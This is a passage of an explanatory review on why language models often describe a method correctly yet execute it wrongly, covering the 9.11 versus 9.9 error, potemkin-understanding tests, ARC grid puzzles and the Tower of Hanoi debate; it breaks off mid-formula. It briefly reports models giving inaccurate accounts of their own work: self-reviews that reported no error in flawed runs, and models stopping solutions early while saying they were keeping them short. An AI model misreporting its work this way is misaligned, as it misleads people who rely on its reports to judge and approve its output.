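# The gap between describing a task correctly and doing it correctly in language models

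## Knowing how, saying how and doing: what is being compared

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often state how to do a task correctly and then do it wrong. They can also do a task correctly and give a wrong account of how they did it. Both mismatches matter because people rely on what a model writes about its own work when they judge what it can do or decide whether its plan is safe to approve.

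Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reported a well-known example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9. The model correctly explained that 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths, then drew the opposite conclusion. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same error and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals, both models gave the textbook method of lining up the decimal points and comparing digit by digit from the left. Claude even used the same pair as its teaching example and compared them correctly. Newer models have since replaced both, so the example illustrates the gap but is weak evidence of what models can do today.

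*Description* here means what a model says about how a task is done, how it did it, or how it will do it. *Execution* means carrying out the steps on a particular case. Each can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The decimals example shows only two of them. A good source for the other two is *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. They asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and graded the two separately.

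| | Execution right | Execution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description right | Claude Sonnet 4 teaches decimal comparison and works the pair 9.90 and 9.11 correctly | Claude Sonnet 4 can state the method, but answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 |
| Description wrong | Claude Sonnet 4 gives an unintended rule for a grid puzzle and produces the right grid | Gemini 2.5 Pro gives an unintended rule for a grid puzzle and produces the wrong grid |

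In the puzzle at the lower left, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and take the second smallest, which happens to give the same result. In the puzzle at the lower right, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encoded each colour, and deleted the first two.

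A description can misstate the task or the model's own procedure, and "wrong" in the bottom row refers to the task. Claude's rule misses what the puzzle was about, but it may well be a true report of what Claude did, since Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean the degree to which a model's account of its reasoning identifies what actually caused its answer. A grid that fits the stated rule is only modest evidence of faithfulness, because quite different computations could produce the same grid.

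### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and denied that knowing how just means knowing more facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments. One is that a stupid player would not become clever merely by hearing any list of truths. Another is that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a proposition first, because this would lead to a regress. People can also consult propositions well or badly, so each consultation would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever start.

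Ryle's argument closest to the decimals example concerns a student who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts the rule and still does not see it. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is "realized in performances which conform to the rule, not in theoretical citations of it". Claude looks much like that student when it has 90 and 11 in front of it and still answers with the wrong number.

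Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to a 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. On their view, knowing how is a kind of knowing that: to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. One objection is that a swimming teacher can point at a swimmer and truly say "that is a way you could swim", and the pupil can believe it and still not know how to swim. Defenders answer that the pupil must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a notion that critics find obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise with an analogy to computer programs. On her account, to represent a task practically is to break it down into the smallest steps that the system in question can execute. By that standard, "compare digit by digit" is practical knowledge only for a system that can reliably compare two digits.

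We can interpret the evidence on language models without settling this debate, because both camps accept that reciting a method is not enough to know how to carry it out. Psychologists turned Ryle's distinction into one between declarative knowledge (facts and rules one can state) and procedural knowledge. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player who may learn the proper technique for a serve as a set of facts and still need practice to hit one with the right timing.

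People show the reverse mismatch too. Ball players jump their gaze ahead of a ball in flight and catch it, but believe their eyes follow it the whole way. The patient known as HM, who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery, got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror. But he needed verbal instructions at the start of each trial to do the task, which makes his case a less clear example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against confusing knowing how to do a task with knowing how to explain it, which is a separate skill.

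Cognitive science also distinguishes *performance* from *competence*, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. Describing and executing are both kinds of performance. (Zhang's title uses "competence" more narrowly, for reliable execution.) A model may fail at either for reasons incidental to the ability of interest. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied",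 and also checked which sentence the model treated as more probable. Models often did better on the probability check, because the demand for an explicit judgement got in the way.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run, called a *forward pass*, goes through a fixed number of layers. The numbers these layers compute are called *activations*, and researchers can read and alter them.

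In basic training, developers adjust the network to make the actual next token in a huge body of text more probable. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. A sentence that states a rule and a line that applies it both count simply as text to predict, a point on which Zhang builds an architectural explanation of the gap.

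Tokenization may cause the decimal error. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 9.11 often splits into "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 splits into "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. This would explain why a model judges 9.11 to be larger, but it doesn't explain as well why Claude handled the same pair correctly in the middle of a lesson.

A model that must answer at once can do very little computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that a single forward pass cannot solve many problems in which each step depends on the one before. A *chain of thought*, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers, eases this limit because each written step becomes input for the next pass. A *reasoning model* is one whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought first. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt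 and Lavie, 2026) describes this training as often starting with step-by-step solutions by people, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for good solutions. In mathematics and programming, software can check the work. Giving a model more room to write can be enough for it to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, so any execution score applies only to the setting in which it was measured.

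Describing a task is also hard to separate from executing it in a chain of thought. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model wrote that one compares the whole numbers first and then the decimal parts, but it then wrote that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), an even smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compares 8.11 with 8.9. It rewrites 0.9 as 0.90 and gets the answer right. These are single printed samples and do not show how often either model succeeds, but they do show where Qwen went wrong. It never gave the two decimal parts the same number of digits. That could be a slip in execution, or "compare the decimal parts" could be an incomplete description, so a strict grader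 and a lenient one would put this answer in different cells of the table.

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. *RocketSmith* (2026), which applies agents to rocket design, lists the usual parts as the model, the tools it can call, and a surrounding program that runs both. An agent's execution includes what it does to files and websites, and its description of the task may be a plan it wrote beforehand or a report it wrote afterwards.

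### Measuring the gap

The natural measure is the error rate in execution among the items that the model described correctly:

$$P(\text{execution wrong} \mid \text{description right}) = \frac{\text{items described correctly but executed wrongly}}{\text{items described correctly}}$$

The *potemkin rate* is one published measure of this kind. Suppose a tester picks 100 tasks and, for each one, asks a model to describe the method and separately gives it a case to solve. The results below are invented.

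| | Execution right | Execution wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description right | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Description wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model described 90 tasks correctly but failed to execute 24 of them, or about 27%. Of the 70 tasks it executed correctly, it misdescribed 4, or about 6%. Execution failed more often when the description was wrong, in 6 of 10 tasks.

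A tester has to pair the results item by item, because the two totals don't show how often the model fails tasks it described correctly. Suppose the model had described 70 of 100 tasks correctly and had also executed 70 correctly. If the 30 failures were on the same tasks in both tests, the model would have executed every task it described correctly, for a failure rate of 0%. If they were on entirely different tasks, it would have failed 30 of the 70 tasks it described correctly, or 43%.

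Even the paired rate needs a baseline. If a question has two possible answers, a model that cannot do the task will still be right about half the time by guessing, so its paired rate will be around 50% and understate the problem. Chance can also inflate the rate. Programs usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a model that executes a task correctly nine times in ten will sometimes be counted as unable to do it. Testing each item several times helps separate consistent failures from occasional slips.

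### When a difference is a dissociation

Here, a *dissociation* means that a model describes a task correctly but fails to do it, or the reverse, and that chance and difficulty don't fully explain the mismatch. Difficulty is harder to rule out than chance, as Singh (2026) shows in *Scaffolding the Strategist*. Singh gave two OpenAI models problems about firms that choose where to locate along a line and then set prices. On three of the questions, a third model judged separately whether an answer named the right principle and whether it carried the principle through. Across 135 such judgements, GPT-4.1-mini turned a correct principle into a correct result once.

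This gap is less striking than it looks, because "the firms should move as far apart as possible" is one sentence from a textbook, while finding the actual locations and prices means solving a two-stage game backwards. A student might well manage the sentence and fail the calculation, and nobody would infer two separate kinds of knowledge. The result for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, is more informative. Its gap closed completely when the prompt made it state principles, then derive predictions, and only then decide. The model could evidently do the task already, but the way it was asked had kept that ability from showing.

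In neurology, a patient with brain damage who does badly on one test and normally on another shows a single dissociation. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, points out that this may only mean that one test is easier. For language models, the easier test is probably often description. Textbooks repeat the rule for comparing decimals in much the same words, for example, whereas a particular pair of numbers may hardly appear at all.

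Part of the remedy is to match the tests. For memory, Damasceno repeats the advice that two tests should require the same kind of remembering and differ only in whether the material is verbal. Description and execution are harder to match because they are meant to be different tasks, but researchers can use a comparison group instead. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, a study of language loss after brain damage, counts a patient's gap between two tasks only if it exceeds the gap expected in a control sample. If people or other models also score 20 points higher at stating a method than at using it, a 20-point gap in the model under test is not unusual.

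A *double dissociation* is stronger evidence. In neurology, it requires a second patient who fails where the first succeeded and succeeds where the first failed. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, use a version suited to experiments, in which one change in conditions raises one score and lowers the other. For example, extra training on worked sums might raise a model's execution score from 60 to 80 while lowering its description score from 90 to 75. If both scores depended on a single underlying ability $s$, and more of it never made either score worse, the rise in execution would mean that $s$ went up and the fall in description would mean that $s$ went down. Both cannot be true, so the scores must depend on at least two things. This argument holds even if one test is much harder than the other, because it relies only on the direction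 of the changes. Finding some items in both mismatch cells of the table, like the 24 and the 4 above, is not enough to show a double dissociation, because random errors alone could put them there.

Even a double dissociation would not show that a model keeps description and execution in separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites older work in which double dissociations appeared in connectionist networks, which were made of simple connected units and had no separate modules to damage. Language models are also connectionist networks, so Zhang's stronger claim, that they develop distinct pathways for explaining a procedure and for executing it, needs evidence from inside the network as well as from test scores.

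## Paired tests: a model explains a concept, then uses it

In a paired test, researchers ask a model to explain a concept and then give it a task that depends on that concept. The best-known study of this kind is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). In its opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but produced words that didn't rhyme when the researchers asked it to write in that scheme. When they asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

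### Keystones and potemkins

People trust exams even though an exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute this trust to people misunderstanding concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for the definition will expose the mistake. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that only someone who understands the concept will answer entirely correctly.

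To put this formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set $S\subseteq\mathcal{X}$ for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f=f^*$$

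A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if its interpretation $f$ matches $f^*$ on every string in $S$ but differs from it on some other string. Any string on which the two differ is a *potemkin*. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

Taken literally, the definition attributes potemkin understanding to any model that misjudges a single string, even if it errs only once in ten thousand cases. The definition also assumes that each model has a single fixed interpretation, which fits badly with a model that writes a line as a rhyme and then classifies it as not rhyming. The interesting question is therefore how often potemkins occur.

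### What the models got wrong

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models: Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They used each concept's definition as its keystone. The researchers graded the models' 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%).

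The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. In classification, the model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance under added constraints, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that includes a given word. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. The *potemkin rate* is the conditional error rate described earlier, applied to these tasks. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

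The first figure is easy to misread because it is twice the models' actual classification error, which was about 27.5%. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error to make 1 stand for pure guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its error rate is $(1-k)/2$, and twice that is $1-k$, the share on which it guessed. But nobody has shown that the models' errors came from guessing, so the raw rate is safer to quote.

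A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, and so halves all three columns. Only the classification column should be halved, because the researchers didn't double the other two. Readers can check this in the published results, where GPT-4o's generation rate in game theory is 0.78, or seven of nine concepts. Half of that would be three and a half concepts, which is not a possible count.

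The next table gives undoubled error rates by domain, as simple averages over the seven models.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The spread suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the gap. Some game theory prompts required a three-by-three payoff matrix with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses). Others required a game whose equilibrium has a player choose one action with a stated probability. A student who can define these terms might well fail to construct such a game, and two of the models failed every time. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects game theory. The models also had to spot psychological biases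 in posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting", and three hired psychologists decided the right answers by majority. Some of those labels are surely open to dispute.

In an extreme case, Singh's problems about competing firms, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle about 37 times but applied it correctly only once, a conditional error rate of 97%. The rates vary so widely that no single potemkin rate can describe a model.

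### When a model disagrees with itself

A model might misuse a concept because it has a wrong but stable idea of it, or because it applies no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query for each example, whether it was an instance of the concept. *Incoherence* is twice the rate at which a model contradicts its original label. The average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03.

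They also built an automated test that starts from a question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions and answers each one. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. In a new query, the same model then grades the answers, and every grade other than the expected one counts as a potemkin. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

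The average rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that if the grader rejects a wrong answer, the model misunderstood when it answered, and if the grader rejects a right one, the model misunderstood when it graded. Wrong answers that the grader accepts aren't counted, so the true rate can only be higher. Each conflict does contain at least one mistake, but the mistake may not be about the concept, so the rate is more accurately described as a lower bound on mistakes. A model may write a question harder than the original, make an arithmetic error, or plant an "error" that leaves the answer correct.

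The two tests rank the models very differently:

| | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The LessWrong post points out this pattern in the reasoning models and asks for an explanation. A model may write a bad example, judge it by the same bad standard, and so score perfectly on coherence. Another possibility is that some models approve nearly everything they are shown. A grader that always answered "correct" would accept all the planted errors and score 1 on the automated test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to that, at 0.86. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

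A later study supports the first possibility. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) compared ten models' self-consistency with how often each one repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. Ten models is a small sample, but within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. Still, the study found no sign that a model that agrees with itself is more likely to be right.

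### Would people do better?

The argument about keystones assumes that any person who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this. The anonymous critic in the LessWrong post objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and that other people can give good examples of something they couldn't define. The critic still guesses that people would fail less often than 20–30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That guess may be right for haiku but seems less likely to hold for payoff matrices.

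One objection the researchers anticipated is that a definition alone is too little to serve as a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and tested whether the model then answered ten further questions correctly. The larger keystones improved results only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, would meet it only 35% of the time.

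The other objection is that people would fail the tasks too. The paper responds with examples of failures that nobody who understood the concept would make. The researchers chose these examples to make that point, so the examples show that such failures occur, but not what share of the 40% they make up.

An older study did measure people. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that people need in order to produce it. In symbols, with $\mathbf{g}$ for performance at generating and $\mathbf{u}$ for performance at understanding on a task $t$, their hypothesis is

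$$\mathbf{g}(\text{human},t)=\mathbf{g}(\text{model},t)\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbf{u}(\text{human},t)-\mathbf{u}(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. A person who writes as well as the model should, in other words, understand clearly better than the model does. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same material in two forms, once to write a response and once to pick the right response from several. For the human side, crowd workers did the picking, while the writing came from responses that people had already written for the datasets. On 10 of 13 datasets at least one model beat people at writing and lost to them at picking, and on 7 both models did. When the wrong options for a summarising task became subtle, GPT-4's accuracy at picking fell from 100% to 19%, while people's accuracy on such tasks stayed high.

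This is good evidence that the models of 2023 had different strengths from people, which is the kind of difference the potemkin argument depends on. But it doesn't supply the missing baseline. Picking a summary is also a way of carrying out a task, so the study compared two kinds of execution, and the people in it never had to define anything. In a further test, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. For that test, West and colleagues assumed, without checking, that people can answer questions about their own stories.

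### Newer models

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies the design to five newer ones: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. It uses grid puzzles from ARC, the collection on which ConceptARC is modelled. The "definition" is a Python program that must turn any input grid into the right output. In separate sessions, the model must also classify pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

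The published counts are enough to calculate the conditional error rate. The next table pools all five models and includes only puzzles where the model's program passed every example.

| Error rate after a correct program | 400 public puzzles | 50 new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a pair | 7% | 19% |
| Making a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Working backwards | 10% | 30% |

The gap persists in these models and is much wider on the new puzzles, although the last two figures in that column come from only 128 attempts each. The public puzzles are an easy setting because at least some developers have trained models on them. These rates don't measure progress since 2025, because coloured grids are too different from sonnets for the two sets of rates to be directly comparable.

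Beger and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. But a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is expected, and the error rates in the table are better evidence. The 21% are presumably cases where the program passed the examples but was still slightly wrong.

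Another result reverses the 2025 picture, in which describing was easier than doing. Writing the program was the hardest task for two of the five models on the public puzzles and for all five on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct program for 25% of the new puzzles and worked backwards successfully on 71%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program had to work on hundreds of grids and a backwards answer on only one. Even so, describing is no longer the easier part when the description has to be exact and isn't in any textbook.

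Dong Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, also ruled out textbook definitions by inventing the physics. (This is not the Zhang who reported the decimals example.) Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of a world with unfamiliar laws, worked out the rules, and restated them precisely. In a fresh session, each model then predicted new cases from its own rules. In the hardest world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics, which suggests that a familiar relation displaced the one the model had just written down. None of the 15 runs in that world passed every required stage. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

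Mancoridis and Hitzig ran a successor to the incoherence test on 491 concepts, with models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They corrected the scores for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. The mean of the two corresponds to an incoherence of 0.22, the same as in 2025, though the concepts and most of the models were different. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, within the margin of error of guessing.

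### Knowing two numbers and comparing them wrongly

A pair of tasks would be better matched if the second were so simple that difficulty could hardly explain a failure. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and compared the answers with the models' own figures for each river. Anyone with both figures only needs to see which is larger, but the models often gave answers that contradicted their own figures.

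The researchers traced many of these choices to shortcuts based on three cues: how well known each entity is, which one the question mentions first, and which words tend to occur together. For smaller models, a simple statistical formula that used only these cues predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Random errors in a model's estimates of two rivers' lengths could sometimes put them in the wrong order, but those errors would not depend on which river the question names first.

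Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their figures more when those figures were reliable, but models with 7 to 8 billion did not. Writing a chain of thought made models of every size more likely to use the figures. This suggests that the models had the knowledge but often didn't use it when asked a direct question. The strongest current models usually write a chain of thought before they answer, so the result probably applies to them mainly when they must answer immediately.

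### Naming a bias after the fact

Models can also describe a fault in their own judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an older writer in 38 of 42 trials. The model's overall accuracy was 23%, compared with 33% for guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88%.

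After many of the sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Lee concludes that the model that describes the bias most fluently is also the most strongly influenced by it.

The evidence for that is thin. GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate, at 25%, and used the word in only 2 of 114 explanations, so among the weak models, mentioning stereotypes had little to do with accuracy. Lee counted a word stem and did not check in each case whether the model was blaming itself. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek V4 could not act on its diagnosis. Diagnosing an error is also much easier once someone has revealed the answer. Lee also chose three texts that run against the stereotype and had no people attempt the task, so human readers might have made the same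 mistake.

Another condition in the study is closer to a real paired test because the models received the relevant insight before the task. Lee added a sentence that correctly identified the cause of the error, telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4, which later described the same cause readily, scored 18%, not detectably different from its earlier 23%.

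### What a paired test can establish

A paired test can show, without any theory of understanding, whether a good explanation from a model is enough reason to skip testing its work. For the models and tasks above, a good explanation is not enough. Researchers also have to rule out chance before calling the mismatch a dissociation, and most of these studies gave each model only one or two attempts at an item.

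Beger and colleagues did test repetition, on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. When they ran each of the five tests once more, GPT-5.4 failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When they ran a single typical test five times instead, it failed at least once in 20.2%. Most of the failures on these puzzles were therefore of a kind that repeating one test would also expose, and they look more like unreliability than a gap between knowing a rule and using it. But choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed excluded most of those where it could state the rule but consistently failed to apply it, so the experiment can't show how common those are.

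Paired tests are also a poor way to find out why a model failed. To write a haiku, a model has to know the 5-7-5 pattern, count syllables in text that it receives as tokens, and find words that fit the theme. The definition covers only the pattern. A model that defines the haiku perfectly but writes a line of six syllables may understand haiku well and be bad at counting. To find out, a researcher would have to spell out the steps, check that the model can do each one separately, and see which one goes wrong when the model does them in sequence.

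## Execution experiments: the procedure is supplied and the model must follow it

Execution experiments put the whole method in the prompt, unlike a definition such as that of the haiku, which leaves part of it out. The model only has to carry out the method, and researchers can make the task longer without making the method harder to state. Because the description is correct for every item, the ordinary error rate equals the conditional error rate defined earlier.

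A model that is given a method may still fail because it ignores the method, makes a mistake on one step of a long series, loses its place, or stops early. Much of the debate about these experiments is over which of these happened.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves $M(n)$ is therefore

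$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A program checked every move. The models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit.

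The researchers then added the recursive method to the prompt as pseudocode, a program outline written for human readers. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. This surprised them because finding a solution should take far more computation than following one.

The instructions' failure to help is less surprising if the models already knew the method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models followed the right plan for many moves before they went wrong. On this reading, the experiment suggests that the failure was in execution, but it doesn't show that models can't benefit from instructions.

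Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this objection with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. Supplying the method didn't help there either. But the pseudocode for this puzzle is a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. They also told the model only that it "can use" the algorithm. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well a model carries out a fixed list of steps.

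In the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the real obstacle was the length of the answer. (The comment credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Models sometimes stopped partway through a solution and wrote that they were keeping it short. Writing out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would have taken over 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints those moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

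Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. They dropped the unsolvable cases in a revised version.

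The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop. But a decision to stop early can't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

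Lawsen's program test is better evidence for the gap than against it. A program is a description of the method, exact enough for a computer to follow. Models that could write the program but still failed at eight disks were describing the task correctly and executing it wrongly. Asking for 15 disks doesn't make the test harder, since the same few lines work for any number. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may also have remembered the program.

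In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length argument by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten attempts for each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't have been the only obstacle. But all 255 moves of the eight-disk solution still had to be right, and Gemini had to work out from the position where it was in the solution. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal but kept looping back to earlier positions.

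The same researchers repeated River Crossing with solvable cases only. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings, but a solver can get everyone over by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The hardest cases were small ones, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi, unlike the 100-pair crossing, requires a solver to keep track of a changing arrangement.

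*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on freshly generated problems, leaving out any whose solution would not fit in the model's output. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of the open-weight models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. With seven disks, which take 127 moves, reasoning models got to about move 89 before failing, and other models to about move 23.

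### How small errors add up

A model does not need to misunderstand anything to fail a long task. Sinha and colleagues make this precise with a simple formula. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that it never repairs one. It then completes $H$ steps without an error with probability $p^H$. To find the length at which success falls to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

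$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

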